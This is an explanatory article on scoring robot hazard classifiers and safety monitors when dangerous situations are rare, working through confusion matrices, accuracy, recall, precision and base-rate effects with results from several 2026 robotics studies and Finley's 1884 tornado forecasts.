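# Measuring how well robot safety classifiers catch rare hazards

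## Hazard classifiers in robots and the counts used to score them

A hazard classifier is a model that labels a robot's current situation as safe or as one of several degrees or kinds of danger. While the robot works, the classifier takes in camera images, sometimes together with distance readings from a laser scanner (LiDAR) and odometry, the robot's own record of its speed and turning. It outputs a label or a probability of danger, and the control software responds by slowing the robot, stopping it or calling a person for help.

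Robots have long avoided walls and table legs with distance sensors alone, and for those obstacles distance is most of what matters. Many other dangers depend on more than distance. *EMBGUARD* (Choi, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a plant on a windowsill with a power strip directly below it. Watering the plant is dangerous while moving the power strip away is harmless, and a laser scanner returns the same distances in both cases. Models that take in the whole image are attractive because they could in principle catch the difference. But dangerous moments make up a small share of a robot's working day, which complicates every measure of how well a classifier catches them.

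### Three ways to build one

The quickest way to build a hazard classifier is to write a prompt for a general vision-language model (VLM), which takes images and text and answers in text. In *Assessing Vision-Language Models for Early Prediction of Unsafe Situations in Robotics*, Farooq, Arrieta and colleagues (2026) tested three openly available VLMs of 7 to 8 billion parameters without training them on robot recordings. Each model received between 2 and 32 consecutive camera frames, ending with the present one, and in one version of the test also received odometry and LiDAR readings. The prompt defined a safe scene as one with enough free space that the robot need not slow, stop or swerve. A potentially unsafe scene may soon become dangerous if the robot keeps moving, and an unsafe scene involves contact, extreme closeness or a collision the robot can no longer avoid. The researchers left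 numerical distance limits out of the prompt because they had used such limits to assign the correct labels, and including them could have revealed the labelling rules.

A prompt needs no training data, and a developer can rewrite it in minutes, but a different wording may produce different labels.

Choi and colleagues took the second route and trained a VLM specifically as a guard. They fine-tuned two small versions of Qwen3-VL (2 and 4 billion parameters) on about 15,100 examples, each pairing an image with an action the robot proposes to take. The guard returns whether the action is risky, which of seven categories the risk belongs to (fire, electrical, cuts and so on), and a description of the hazard. The training set includes the same hazard with a risky action and with a harmless one, and the same action with and without the hazard. The guard therefore has to judge the action and the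 hazard together, as in the case of the plant and the power strip.

The remaining form is much smaller and sits inside the robot's own control model. Many recent robots run on a policy, a network that turns camera images and an instruction into movements. A policy built on a VLM is called a vision-language-action model. While the policy computes the next movement, its layers produce thousands of intermediate numbers, called activations, and a lightweight monitor can detect signs of danger in them. In *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features*, Ahmed, Nag and colleagues (2026) train a second network to rewrite these activations as a long list of features, only a few of which are active at any moment. They keep the features that reliably match a describable fact, such as the gripper being near the bowl. At every step, a weighted sum of those features' recent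 activity gives one score. The alarm sounds once the score has stayed above a set level for several frames in a row, so a single noisy frame cannot trigger it.

Such a monitor does not always need examples of failures. In *Progress Probes P²*, Bhardwaj, Duan and colleagues (2026) train one on successful runs only. It uses the policy's activations to estimate what fraction of the task remains, then compares this with the fraction expected at that step. If successful runs last 100 steps on average, the expected fraction at step 60 is 0.4. An estimate of 0.7 would mean the robot is behind by 0.3. A large enough lag raises the alarm. The monitor adds little computation because it reuses activations the policy has already computed. However, it needs access to the policy's internals, which makers of closed models do not provide, as *ActProbe* (2026) points out.

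Monitors on internal features usually learn to detect task failure, which is different from a hazard. A robot arm can fail to grasp a bowl without hurting anyone, or deliver the bowl but strike someone's hand on the way. *SAFE* (2025), an earlier monitor of this type, produces a single failure score and was trained on runs labelled as failed or successful, with no label for physical danger. The arithmetic below applies to either kind of monitor, provided the positive class is specified. Here the positive class is the unsafe class, the label for the dangerous state that the classifier is meant to catch.

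### What the robot does with the output

In the simplest arrangement, the classifier is a gate. *HazardArena* (2026) describes a VLM judge that either allows the policy's action or replaces it with an instruction to hold still. In *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters*, Tabbara, Yang and Sibai (2026) have a learned estimator rate each proposed action, and the robot switches to a second policy trained for safety when the rating falls below a margin. *Calibrated Predictive Safety for Heterogeneous Robots* (2026) gives escalating steps for when no acceptable action is available: the robot brakes, backs up to the last state from which it had a safe move, plans again with more options, and finally requests a human operator. In *When to Act, Ask, or Learn* (2026), a VLM checks several candidate actions, and if none clearly fits the task, the system can ask the user a question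 or request retraining of the policy.

*Vision-Language-Action Safety* (2026), a survey, notes that a slow diagnosis can allow the collision it is meant to prevent. This is one reason small monitors remain attractive even though large VLMs can describe a hazard in words.

### Getting a probability out of a VLM

If a classifier outputs a probability rather than only a label, the operator can adjust how readily it flags hazards. The label "safe" does not show whether "unsafe" was a close second. There are several ways to obtain a probability from a model that normally outputs text.

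One way to get a confidence score from a VLM is to use the token probabilities of its answer. A VLM writes one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time, and before each one it computes a probability for every token it could write next. If each label is a single token, one can rescale the probabilities of the competing labels to add up to one. Labels of several tokens need a rule for combining the probabilities. *Small Vision-Language Models Know When They Are Wrong But Cannot Say So* (Ferdous, 2026) uses the average, while *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (Kim and Kang, 2026) uses the geometric mean. The choice of rule can change the score a lot. For a two-token answer with probabilities 0.9 and 0.4, the average is 0.65, the geometric mean is 0.60, and the plain product, which is the probability of the whole sequence, is 0.36.

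A developer can also skip the text output and add a small output layer that maps the model's activations to a score *s*, then converts *s* to a probability with the logistic function 1/(1 + e^(−*s*)). A score of 0 becomes 0.5, and a score of −2 becomes about 0.12. The layer needs labelled examples to train on, but Tabbara and colleagues point out that a VLM's own yes-or-no answers can serve as the labels.

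One can also ask the model to state its confidence as a number. Yang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *The Mirage of Calibrated Confidence*, study VLMs that give a score from 0 to 10 after their answer. For some measurements, they replace the written score with the average of all possible scores, weighted by the probability the model assigns to each, and divide by 10. If the model assigns probability 0.3 to "8", 0.5 to "9" and 0.2 to "10", the result is 0.24 + 0.45 + 0.20 = 0.89.

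A classifier's stated confidence usually refers to its answer, which is usually "safe". With two classes, 0.9 confidence in "safe" leaves 0.1 for danger. With three classes, the stated confidence is not enough to determine how the remaining 0.1 is divided between "potentially unsafe" and "unsafe".

Different ways of getting a probability can give different values for the same answer. Ferdous found that stated confidence and token probability diverged in two small VLMs tested on deliberately degraded food photographs. Yang and colleagues found that stated confidence often barely changes when they alter the reasoning before it. Token probability has a weakness too. Kim and Kang, using text-only models, held each answer fixed, changed only the prompt text before it, and got different scores. None of these tests involved a robot, but they are reason enough to ask how testers obtained any published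 probability of danger. The section on calibration covers whether such probabilities match how often danger occurs.

To turn a classifier's probabilities into alarms, someone has to choose a threshold, the predicted probability of danger above which the system raises an alarm. If a classifier assigns a frame 0.45 for safe, 0.35 for potentially unsafe and 0.20 for unsafe, a system that acts on the most likely label drives on. Given the same prediction, a system with a threshold of 0.15 on the unsafe class stops. Ahmed and colleagues set their alarm level from successful runs, at the score where a small fixed fraction of those runs would produce a false alarm.

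### Four outcomes and the ratios built on them

Each time a classifier judges a frame, one of four things happens. The frame is truly unsafe and the alarm sounds (a hit), or it is truly unsafe and the alarm stays silent (a miss). If the frame is truly safe, an alarm is a false alarm and silence is a correct all-clear. Statistics texts call these true positives, false negatives, false positives and true negatives. A table of the four counts is a confusion matrix. Here is an invented one for 100 frames, of which 4 are unsafe:

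| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truly unsafe | 3 hits | 1 miss | 4 |
| Truly safe | 12 false alarms | 84 correct all-clears | 96 |
| Total | 15 | 85 | 100 |

Four ratios come straight out of the table:

- Prevalence is the share of all cases that truly belong to a class: for the unsafe class, 4 of 100, or 4%.
- Recall is the share of truly dangerous cases that the classifier labels dangerous: 3 of 4, or 75%.
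- Precision is the share of alarms that are truly dangerous cases: 3 of 15, or 20%.
- The false-alarm rate is the share of truly safe cases that the classifier labels dangerous: 12 of 96, or 12.5%.

Precision and the false-alarm rate are easy to confuse because both involve the 12 false alarms. Precision is the fraction of alarms that are correct, while the false-alarm rate is the fraction of safe frames that are wrongly flagged. A classifier can therefore flag only one safe frame in eight and still be wrong in four alarms out of five.

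The figure of 4 unsafe frames in 100 is based on the recordings that Farooq and colleagues used, in which 1,419 of 34,912 frames (4.06%) are unsafe. Prevalence depends on the set of cases and on the definition of danger. Another 8,497 frames in the same recordings are labeled "potentially unsafe", and counting those as dangerous raises the prevalence to about 28%. In the training set of Choi and colleagues, roughly 52% of the pairs are risky, because a guard needs many examples of both kinds to learn from. Tabbara and colleagues deliberately included many violations in their collection of simulated robot runs, so 88.6% of the runs contain at least one. A ratio from one of these sets may therefore not hold for a robot in a corridor.

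The unit of counting also matters. The 12 false alarms above could be one mistaken alarm that lasts 12 frames or 12 separate alarms, and a person walking beside the robot would experience the two cases very differently. Bhardwaj and colleagues count by run. Their false-alarm rate is the share of successful runs in which the monitor fires at any point, so a single bad frame makes the whole run count as a false alarm. They also label a successful run 1 and a failed run 0, while *SAFE* does the reverse, so a reader comparing the two has to check what the 1 stands for.

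### Why the two errors do not weigh the same

When a classifier misses a hazard, the robot continues what it was doing, such as rolling towards someone who has stepped backwards into its path. Any harm falls on that person and may be irreversible. Farooq and colleagues single out a confident "safe" label on an unsafe scene as especially harmful, because high confidence removes the last cue that might have prompted the system to slow down.

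A false alarm usually wastes time, as when the robot halts in an empty corridor or an operator looks up from other work. One such stop is trivial, but they add up, and people who see a machine stop for nothing all day may begin to override it. Stopping can also cause harm, for example in a doorway that others need or halfway through lifting something heavy. *Calibrated Predictive Safety for Heterogeneous Robots* states that a system that is safe only because it stops constantly is not useful.

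Robots that work around people see many scenes that look dangerous but are not, such as someone chopping vegetables with a knife next to a kitchen robot. *EgoSafetyBench* (Panpatil, Singh and colleagues, 2026) asks a guard to leave such activity alone while still catching real hazards. Closeness alone is also a poor signal of danger. *Probing Collision Grounding in Vision-Language Models for Safe Human-Robot Collaboration* (2026) argues that a monitor should respond when contact is becoming physically dangerous, which requires tracking whether the distance is shrinking and which part of the robot is near which surface. A monitor that fires whenever a person is near would rarely miss a collision with a person, but it would make a shared kitchen unworkable.

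Lowering the threshold generally reduces misses but adds false alarms, so somebody has to decide how many needless stops are acceptable to prevent one missed hazard. The classifier in the table made 12 false alarms and 1 miss. That may be too many false alarms for a slow, padded robot in a storeroom, because its bumps do little damage and its stops hold up the work. Next to a frail patient, the one miss matters more than the 12 needless stops.

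## Why overall accuracy hides missed hazards

Accuracy is the share of all cases that a classifier labels correctly. The classifier in the table of 100 frames above made 3 hits and 84 correct all-clears, so its accuracy is 87%. A system that never raised an alarm would miss all 4 unsafe frames but label all 96 safe frames correctly, for an accuracy of 96%. That is nine points higher, even though this system detects no hazards and the classifier catches three out of four.

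The arithmetic is correct. Accuracy gives every frame the same weight, and nearly all the frames are safe.

### Accuracy as a weighted average of recalls

Splitting the correct answers by their true class shows exactly how much a rare class can matter. Suppose a test has *N* cases, *n* of them belong to a given class, and the classifier labels *t* of those *n* correctly. Accuracy is the sum of *t* over all classes, divided by *N*. Multiplying and dividing each class's term by its own *n* changes nothing and gives

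accuracy = sum over classes of (*n*/*N*) × (*t*/*n*)

The first factor is the prevalence of the class. The second is its recall, which we use here for any class, not just the unsafe one, to mean the share of cases in the class that the classifier labels correctly. Accuracy is therefore the average of the class recalls, weighted by prevalence. In the table, recall is 3/4 on the unsafe frames and 84/96 on the safe ones, so accuracy is 0.04 × 0.75 + 0.96 × 0.875 = 0.03 + 0.84 = 0.87.

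If hazards make up 4% of the test frames, they can add at most 4 points to overall accuracy. A classifier that catches every hazard scores only 4 points higher than one that misses them all, if the two treat safe frames identically. A change of just over 4 points in recall on the safe frames moves accuracy by the same amount, and a slightly different prompt can cause a change that large.

The identity also means that catching one more hazard raises accuracy by exactly as much as avoiding one false alarm. A developer who tunes a classifier for accuracy will therefore accept one missed collision to avoid two needless stops, a trade that few people who share a corridor with the robot would agree to.

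### Three navigation robots and 96 configurations

A test by Farooq and colleagues on 25 real recordings shows how much overall accuracy can hide. Fifteen of the recordings come from HuRoN, a public dataset of a robot moving indoors among pedestrians. The company PAL Robotics made three indoors with its TIAGo robot, and seven come from CrowdBot, a public dataset of a robot in outdoor crowds. Each frame's true label came from sensor readings of distance and contact. The last column below gives the accuracy of the best constant answer, which is the highest accuracy a system can get by giving every frame the same label.

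| Source | Frames | Safe | Potentially unsafe | Unsafe | Best constant answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HuRoN | 16,862 | 15,273 | 1,378 | 211 | "safe", 90.6% |
| PAL Robotics | 9,249 | 5,518 | 2,769 | 962 | "safe", 59.7% |
| CrowdBot | 8,801 | 4,205 | 4,350 | 246 | "potentially unsafe", 49.4% |
| All | 34,912 | 24,996 | 8,497 | 1,419 | "safe", 71.6% |

The three VLMs, Qwen2.5-VL, InternVL and LLaVA-OneVision, all worked zero-shot, from the prompt alone. Each model ran with 16 lengths of camera history, both with and without the odometry and LiDAR readings, giving 96 configurations across the three models. Every configuration labelled all 34,912 frames.

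The highest accuracy among the 96 configurations was 73.37%, from Qwen with 28 camera frames and no sensor readings. The highest recall on the unsafe class in any configuration was 1.06%, or about 15 of the 1,419 unsafe frames.

The paper reports accuracy and all three recalls for one configuration, Qwen with 32 camera frames, so readers can check the identity against reported results. Qwen's recall was 91.71% on safe frames, 30.94% on potentially unsafe frames and 0% on unsafe frames.

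| Class | Prevalence | Recall | Contribution to accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 71.60% | 91.71% | 65.66 points |
| Potentially unsafe | 24.34% | 30.94% | 7.53 points |
| Unsafe | 4.06% | 0% | 0 points |
| Total | 100% | | 73.19% |

The total matches the accuracy that Farooq and colleagues report. Nine tenths of it comes from safe frames. If the same model had caught all 1,419 unsafe frames, its accuracy would have risen only to 77.25%. A reader comparing 73% with 77% would hardly guess that the first model fails to detect the dangerous state while the second never misses it.

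A program that labels every frame "safe" without looking at it is right on 24,996 of 34,912 frames, or 71.6%. Qwen beats it by 1.6 points, or 557 frames. Qwen correctly labelled 2,629 potentially unsafe frames, which the program gets wrong, but mislabelled 2,072 safe frames, which the program gets right. Neither caught any frames in the unsafe class.

Only 19 of the 96 configurations score above 71.6%. All 19 use Qwen, 16 with camera frames alone and 3 with sensor readings added. No InternVL or LLaVA-OneVision configuration scores above 67%. A program that gives the best constant answer separately for each dataset scores 72.0%, and 16 configurations beat it.

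Accuracy can also point the wrong way when a change helps. At 32 frames, adding odometry and LiDAR readings lowered Qwen's accuracy from 73.19% to 72.78%. Yet its recall on potentially unsafe frames rose from 30.94% to 50.43%, about 1,650 more frames correctly flagged as risky. The identity accounts for the difference: recall on safe frames must have fallen to about 84.5%, which is some 1,800 more needless warnings. Whether that is a good trade depends on the robot. Accuracy records it as a small loss, because 1,800 is more than 1,650. (Macro-F1, which gives each class equal weight, rose from 40.88% to 44.87%.)

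Farooq and colleagues also tested whether the differences between models were larger than chance would produce. Qwen was significantly more accurate than both competitors at all 16 history lengths with camera frames alone, and at 15 of 16 with sensor readings. This is good evidence that Qwen labels more frames correctly, but it doesn't help in choosing a model to detect the dangerous state, where all three failed almost completely. The researchers recommend reading accuracy alongside Macro-F1 and the recall of each class.

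Farooq and colleagues suggest that the models missed unsafe frames because images from the moment of contact may be blurred or blocked. That may explain some misses, but I doubt it explains nearly all of them, since frames count as unsafe on distance alone and many need not involve any contact. In half of the configurations the prompt also included the distance to obstacles, and recall on the unsafe class stayed just as low. The prompt's wording may have contributed. Its definition of "unsafe" is narrow and gives no distances, so a model shown a pedestrian half a metre away could reasonably choose "potentially unsafe".

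A recall of 0% on the unsafe class doesn't show how serious the misses were, because it counts an unsafe frame labeled "potentially unsafe", at which a cautious robot would slow down, the same as one labeled "safe". The researchers' more hopeful conclusion, that VLMs can support early safety monitoring, is based on "potentially unsafe" labels that came before the dangerous event. The section on warnings over time discusses these labels.

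### Finley's tornadoes

Weather forecasters faced the same problem in the nineteenth century. In the spring of 1884, John Finley, a sergeant in the US Army Signal Corps, forecast "tornado" or "no tornado" for 18 districts of the United States. Murphy (1996), in *The Finley Affair*, pooled the results into one table of 2,803 forecasts. Finley forecast a tornado 100 times and was right 28 times. He missed another 23 tornadoes and correctly forecast "no tornado" 2,680 times, which gave him an accuracy of 96.6%. Some districts reached 100% for all three months, according to *Finley (1884) Tornado Forecasts*, a teaching page from the Australian weather research group CAWCR, but any district with no tornadoes and no tornado forecasts gets that score automatically. Within two months of publication, the geologist G. K. Gilbert pointed out that forecasting "no tornado" every time would have been 98.2%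 accurate. He called it a "serious fallacy" to treat the two forecasts as equally difficult when tornadoes are so rare. Finley caught 28 of the 51 tornadoes (55%), while forecasting "no tornado" every time would have caught none.

### Equal numbers of safe and dangerous cases

An obvious fix is to test on equal numbers of dangerous and safe cases. A program that always answers "safe" then scores 50%, which is clearly a poor result. Tabbara and colleagues built such a test to find out whether a VLM could decide, for their safety filter, when a robot arm has broken a rule given in words.

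One test used 500 frames from simulated runs of a robot arm moving objects on a table to evaluate eleven vision-language models (VLMs). Half of the frames showed a failure. Each image paired a view of the scene with the view from a camera on the arm's wrist, and the prompt stated a rule such as "avoid the wine bottle". The correct answers came from the simulator's records. A frame counted as a failure if the arm, or anything it held or pushed, was touching the object to be avoided, or if that object had toppled.

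The first three columns of figures below are theirs. The last column uses the accuracy identity and their two recalls to calculate the accuracy each model would reach if failures made up 4.06% of the frames, which is the share of unsafe frames in the recordings of Farooq and colleagues. This calculation assumes that the recalls would stay the same.

| Model | Recall on failures | Recall on non-failures | Accuracy, equal classes | Accuracy at 4.06% failures |
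|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6 | 56.4% | 95.2% | 75.8% | 93.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 52.8% | 91.2% | 72.0% | 89.6% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 55.2% | 77.6% | 66.4% | 76.7% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 33.2% | 94.8% | 64.0% | 92.3% |
| RoboBrain2.0-32B | 85.6% | 35.6% | 60.6% | 37.6% |
| Cosmos v3 Nano | 9.2% | 98.0% | 53.6% | 94.4% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 30.0% | 74.8% | 52.4% | 73.0% |
| RoboBrain2.5-8B | 1.6% | 100% | 50.8% | 96.0% |
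| Cosmos v2-8b | 1.2% | 100% | 50.6% | 96.0% |
| Cosmos v3 Super | 0% | 100% | 50.0% | 95.9% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 0% | 100% | 50.0% | 95.9% |

Balancing the classes exposes models that almost never report a failure. RoboBrain2.5-8B caught 4 of 250 failures, and its accuracy was 50.8%, barely better than guessing. If 4.06% of cases were failures, the same behaviour would give 96.0% accuracy, tied for the highest in the last column and ahead of Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6, the best model on the balanced set. Anyone choosing a monitor by its accuracy on ordinary robot recordings would therefore pick one of the two models that catch fewer than 2% of failures.

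Even when a test set has equal numbers of failures and safe frames, overall accuracy doesn't show which kind of error a model makes. It is the average of the recalls on the two classes, so models with very different recalls can have similar accuracy. Qwen3-VL-32B scored 64.0% and RoboBrain2.0-32B scored 60.6%, but Qwen3-VL-32B missed 167 of the 250 failures and raised 13 false alarms, while RoboBrain2.0-32B missed 36 and raised 161. A robot relying on Qwen3-VL-32B would continue through most failures, such as knocking over a wine bottle, and one relying on RoboBrain2.0-32B would stop on most safe frames.

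The two GPT models are a clearer example, because the more accurate one caught fewer hazards. GPT-5.5 leads GPT-5.4-mini by 5.6 points in accuracy, yet it caught 132 failures to the smaller model's 138. Its lead comes entirely from raising fewer false alarms, 22 compared with 56. Most people would still prefer GPT-5.5, and probably rightly, since catching six more failures out of 250 doesn't justify 34 more false alarms. But that choice depends on weighing missed hazards against false alarms, which requires both recalls.

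Five of the eleven models met the researchers' test for strong bias, which is at least 95% recall on one class and at most 10% on the other. All five leaned towards "no failure", and the three strongest models also had clearly higher recall on non-failures. Tabbara and colleagues call this the wrong bias for a safety filter. In their experiments with the filter, they defined failure using distances taken from the simulator rather than any VLM's labels.

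In their test on short clips, always answering "failure" scores higher than always answering "safe". The test has 276 windows of ten frames each, and a window counts as a failure if any frame in it breaks the rule. Three models never reported a failure and scored 31.5%. Such models are right only on clean windows, so 87 windows were clean and 189 contained a violation. Always answering "failure" would therefore score 68.5%. Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6, the best of the eleven models, scored 54.7% and caught 37.6% of the failures. Its score is about 14 points below that of always answering "failure", though a reader who assumed balanced classes would think it slightly better than guessing.

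Both studies tested specific versions of models that their makers replace every few months, so recall could differ in newer versions. Results also varied between tests for the same model family. Qwen2.5-VL caught 30% of failures on the tabletop but almost no unsafe frames in the corridors and crowds, where it had a third label to choose from and no specific object to watch for.

### When accuracy is worth reporting, and beside what

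When hazards are rare, accuracy mostly measures how well the classifier labels safe frames. InternVL with 18 camera frames scored 48.86%, the lowest of the 96 configurations. Even if all its correct answers were on safe frames, it mislabelled more than 7,900 of the 24,996 safe frames. An operator can conclude from the accuracy alone that this configuration would interrupt the robot's work very often, but not that it gives worse early warning. InternVL was the least accurate of the three models overall, yet it gave warning before the largest share of unsafe events.

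Overall accuracy guarantees that a classifier catches some hazards only when it exceeds 1 − *p*, where *p* is the prevalence of the unsafe class. In the worst case, every error falls on an unsafe frame, so a classifier with accuracy *A* has a recall on the unsafe class of at least 1 − (1 − *A*)/*p*. When *p* is 4.06%, an accuracy of 95.94% or less guarantees no recall, 98% guarantees about 51%, and 99.5% guarantees about 88%. Rarer hazards require higher accuracy for the same guarantee. On the HuRoN recordings, where only 1.25% of frames are unsafe, an accuracy of 99.5% guarantees a recall of just 60%.

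Accuracy alone is the right measure when the two possible errors are equivalent. Tabbara and colleagues also ran a test of this kind, in which they showed a model two images in shuffled order and asked which was safer. Wrongly choosing the first image is no worse than wrongly choosing the second, and chance accuracy is 50%. GPT-5.5 did best, at 65.2%, while several models gave nearly the same answer whatever the images showed and scored at or near 50%.

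The first figure to report alongside a hazard classifier's accuracy is the accuracy, on the same data, of the best constant model, which gives the same answer for every example. *Model Comparison and Calibration Assessment* (Fissler, Lorentzen and Mayer, 2023), a guide for insurance statisticians, requires the constant model to be among the candidates in every modelling exercise. When a test combines several datasets, each needs its own baseline. An accuracy of 85% would be strong on the PAL Robotics recordings, where the best constant model scores 59.7%, but poor on HuRoN, where it scores 90.6%.

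However, that baseline should not be used as a pass mark, because the classifier at the start of this section scored nine points below the switched-off alarm and was still more useful. The baseline shows how much of a score comes from the data alone, but it cannot rank a monitor that catches hazards against one that does not.

A robot test should also include a simple rule that reads the distance sensor, since a VLM would replace or supplement that sensor. The comparison is hard to make fair when the labels come from the same sensor. In the PAL Robotics recordings, a frame is labeled unsafe when the front laser scanner's nearest reading over two seconds is below 0.35 m. A rule that applied the same limits to the same readings would be right on every frame because it would be repeating the labels.

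Gilbert proposed comparing a forecaster's hits with the number expected by chance. If Finley had scattered his 100 tornado forecasts at random, he could have expected about 1.8 hits (100 × 51/2,803), but he got 28. Gilbert's score subtracts the hits expected by chance. According to Murphy, Finley gets 0.216 on it, where a perfect forecaster gets 1. Later in 1884, the philosopher C. S. Peirce proposed another score, equivalent to recall minus the false-alarm rate, on which Finley gets 0.523. A forecaster who never forecasts a tornado gets 0 on both scores.

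Peirce's score does not depend on prevalence, so a classifier gains nothing by always predicting the common class. But it combines missed hazards and false alarms into one number. On a balanced test set it equals twice the accuracy minus one, so it cannot distinguish the two errors any better than accuracy can. For example, readers cannot tell from Qwen3-VL-32B's score of 0.280 and RoboBrain2.0-32B's score of 0.212 which model is more likely to let a robot hit things and which is more likely to stop it unnecessarily.

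## Recall, precision and false alarms when danger is rare

Recall on the unsafe class is the first metric to check, because a hazard classifier is meant to catch dangerous cases. Recall is calculated only from unsafe cases, so adding a million safe frames of empty corridor would not change it.

Recall is also easy to inflate. A program that sounds the alarm on every frame has a recall of 100%, but its false-alarm rate is also 100% and its precision equals the prevalence. On recordings with 4% unsafe frames, 96 of every 100 alarms are false. A developer who tunes a model for recall alone can get close to this result. Recall therefore needs to be paired with a measure that gets worse when the classifier warns too often.

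### Two instructions for the same scene

*GuardianBench* (Lu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) pairs each of 1,512 household scenes with one hazardous and one harmless instruction, so a classifier that always approves or always warns cannot score well. One scene shows a living room with a scented candle, a lighter, a coffee table and curtains. Lighting the candle on the coffee table is harmless, but lighting it and putting it on the windowsill could set fire to the curtains, even though neither the picture nor the instruction looks dangerous by itself.

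The researchers took their hazards from four international standards on machinery, fire, food hygiene and chemicals. A language model wrote the instructions and scene descriptions, and an image generator drew the scenes. Human experts then scored each hazardous instruction from 1 to 5 for severity and likelihood, and the researchers discarded it if the two scores multiplied to less than 9.

Sixteen VLMs classified all 3,024 combinations of scene and instruction as safe or unsafe. Lu and colleagues report each model's recall on unsafe cases, *U*, and on safe cases, *S*, and combine them in a harmonic mean, 2*US*/(*U* + *S*), which stays close to the smaller recall. A model that always warns has recalls of 100% and 0%, so it scores 0, as does a model that always approves.

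Their other main measure is pair accuracy, the share of scenes where a model judges both instructions correctly. A model that looks only at the picture gives both instructions the same verdict, so its pair accuracy is 0.

The 13 models averaged 30.1% recall on hazardous instructions, 88.1% recall on harmless ones, and 24.1% pair accuracy. These averages leave out three Google models because Google's models are related to the tools that generated the test. The table below shows seven of the 13 models. Its last column, calculated from the two recalls, gives the precision each model would have if 4% of the instructions a robot received were hazardous.

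| Model | Recall, hazardous | Recall, harmless | Harmonic mean | Pair accuracy | Precision at 4% hazardous |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-235B-Thinking | 47.8% | 83.7% | 60.8% | 38.6% | 10.9% |
| Mistral-Large | 47.9% | 76.2% | 58.9% | 33.3% | 7.7% |
| Qwen3-VL-235B-Instruct | 32.6% | 92.1% | 48.2% | 29.2% | 14.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 31.9% | 94.4% | 47.7% | 28.7% | 19.2% |
| Grok-4 | 23.2% | 95.8% | 37.4% | 21.3% | 18.7% |
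| GPT-5.2 | 16.8% | 96.9% | 28.6% | 15.7% | 18.4% |
| Llama-4-Maverick | 15.2% | 97.8% | 26.3% | 14.7% | 22.4% |

Llama-4-Maverick has the best precision in the table and the worst recall. It approves almost everything, so it raises few alarms, true or false. A classifier can score well on precision by rarely warning, or on recall by warning constantly, so neither measure is reliable alone.

The harmonic mean also needs care, because tossing a coin for each instruction would give 50% on both recalls and so a harmonic mean of 50%, better than five of the seven models. The coin's pair accuracy would be 25%, slightly above the average of the 13 models. Yet the models are not guessing. A coin would give the two instructions opposite verdicts in half of the scenes, and those verdicts would be the right way round half the time. The models gave opposite verdicts in only 30.0% of scenes, but were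 right about four times in five when they did. In the other 70%, they gave both instructions the same verdict, usually approval.

Lu and colleagues also had a language model read the explanation given with each wrong verdict. In 78.2% of the missed hazards, the explanation did not mention the part of the scene that made the instruction dangerous, such as the curtains. Explanations do not reliably show how a model reached its answer, but this result suggests that many of the misses came from overlooking an object and comparatively few from misjudging a risk the model had noticed.

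The generated scenes may make the models look worse than they are. The 16 models averaged about 26.7% pair accuracy on those scenes, but 49.4% on a smaller set of 50 real photographs, also with two instructions each. The ranking of the models by recall on hazards was similar in both sets.

The researchers then trained a small model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, on part of the benchmark and tested it on 303 other pairs. Their results show how a developer can accidentally push a model toward constant warning. Before training, the model caught 50.8% of the hazards and approved 56.4% of the harmless instructions. After ordinary fine-tuning on verdicts with written reasons, it caught 301 of the 303 hazards (99.3%), the highest recall of any version, but also flagged 223 of the harmless instructions (73.6%).

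A standard reinforcement-learning method did better, catching 300 hazards with 75 false alarms. Lu and colleagues added a term to the training objective that directly penalises the model for putting probability on the wrong verdict word. This version caught 293 hazards with 18 false alarms, so it missed seven more hazards but raised 57 fewer false alarms. Most households would probably prefer this version, though perhaps not if the seven hazards were all fires. The test pairs came from the same generator as the training pairs, so a recall of 96.7% on them is weak evidence of how well the model would perform in a real kitchen.

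How much to favour recall over precision depends partly on who receives the alarm. Naderi, Shojaei and colleagues (2025), in *Autonomous Construction-Site Safety Inspection Using Mobile Robots*, describe a robot that patrols a building site, compares what it sees with safety regulations and writes a report. They prioritise reducing missed hazards, and report high recall with competitive precision in a laboratory mock-up. A false alarm in a written report takes up a little of the reader's time. False alarms matter more when a guard interrupts the robot's work. Panpatil and colleagues argue that benchmarks with only a safe and an unsafe label obscure how well a guard separates real danger from routine activity that looks alarming.

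### Precision falls as hazards get rarer

Recall and the false-alarm rate each use cases from one true class only, so they don't change when the mix of classes changes. Precision uses both classes and can change enormously. Take *N* frames with prevalence *p*, and a classifier with recall *r* and false-alarm rate *f*. There are *pN* unsafe frames, of which the classifier flags *rpN*. There are (1 − *p*)*N* safe frames, of which it flags *f*(1 − *p*)*N*. Precision is the first count of alarms divided by the sum of both, and *N* cancels:

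precision = *rp* / (*rp* + *f*(1 − *p*))

This is Bayes' rule applied to alarms. Suppose a detector has a recall of 90% and a false-alarm rate of 5%. Its recall would beat that of every model in the table above, and its false-alarm rate would beat all but those of the three most permissive models (Grok-4, GPT-5.2 and Llama-4-Maverick). The table below shows the results it would produce on a million frames.

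| Prevalence | Unsafe frames | Hits | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 500,000 | 450,000 | 25,000 | 94.7% |
| 4% | 40,000 | 36,000 | 48,000 | 42.9% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 100 | 90 | 49,995 | 0.18% |

The detector is the same in every row. On a test set that is half unsafe, 19 alarms in 20 are real. In a workplace where one frame in 10,000 is unsafe, the detector raises about 555 false alarms for every real one.

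Precision is easier to work out in one's head using odds. The odds of danger after an alarm equal the odds before it multiplied by the ratio of recall to the false-alarm rate, which here is 90/5 = 18. At 4% prevalence, the odds before an alarm are 4 to 96, or 1 to 24, so the odds after it are 18 to 24, which is a precision of 43%.

If this detector makes one decision a second, it raises about 180 false alarms an hour, or one every 20 seconds. If one frame in 10,000 is unsafe, an unsafe frame appears every 2.8 hours on average. Over an eight-hour shift, the operator would get roughly 1,440 false alarms and two or three real ones, and would probably stop responding partway through the shift.

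When hazards are this rare, precision depends much more on the false-alarm rate than on recall. Raising recall from 90% to 100% lifts precision only from 0.18% to 0.20%. At 90% recall, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 5% to about 0.009%, or one false alarm in 11,000 safe frames, for half of the alarms to be real.

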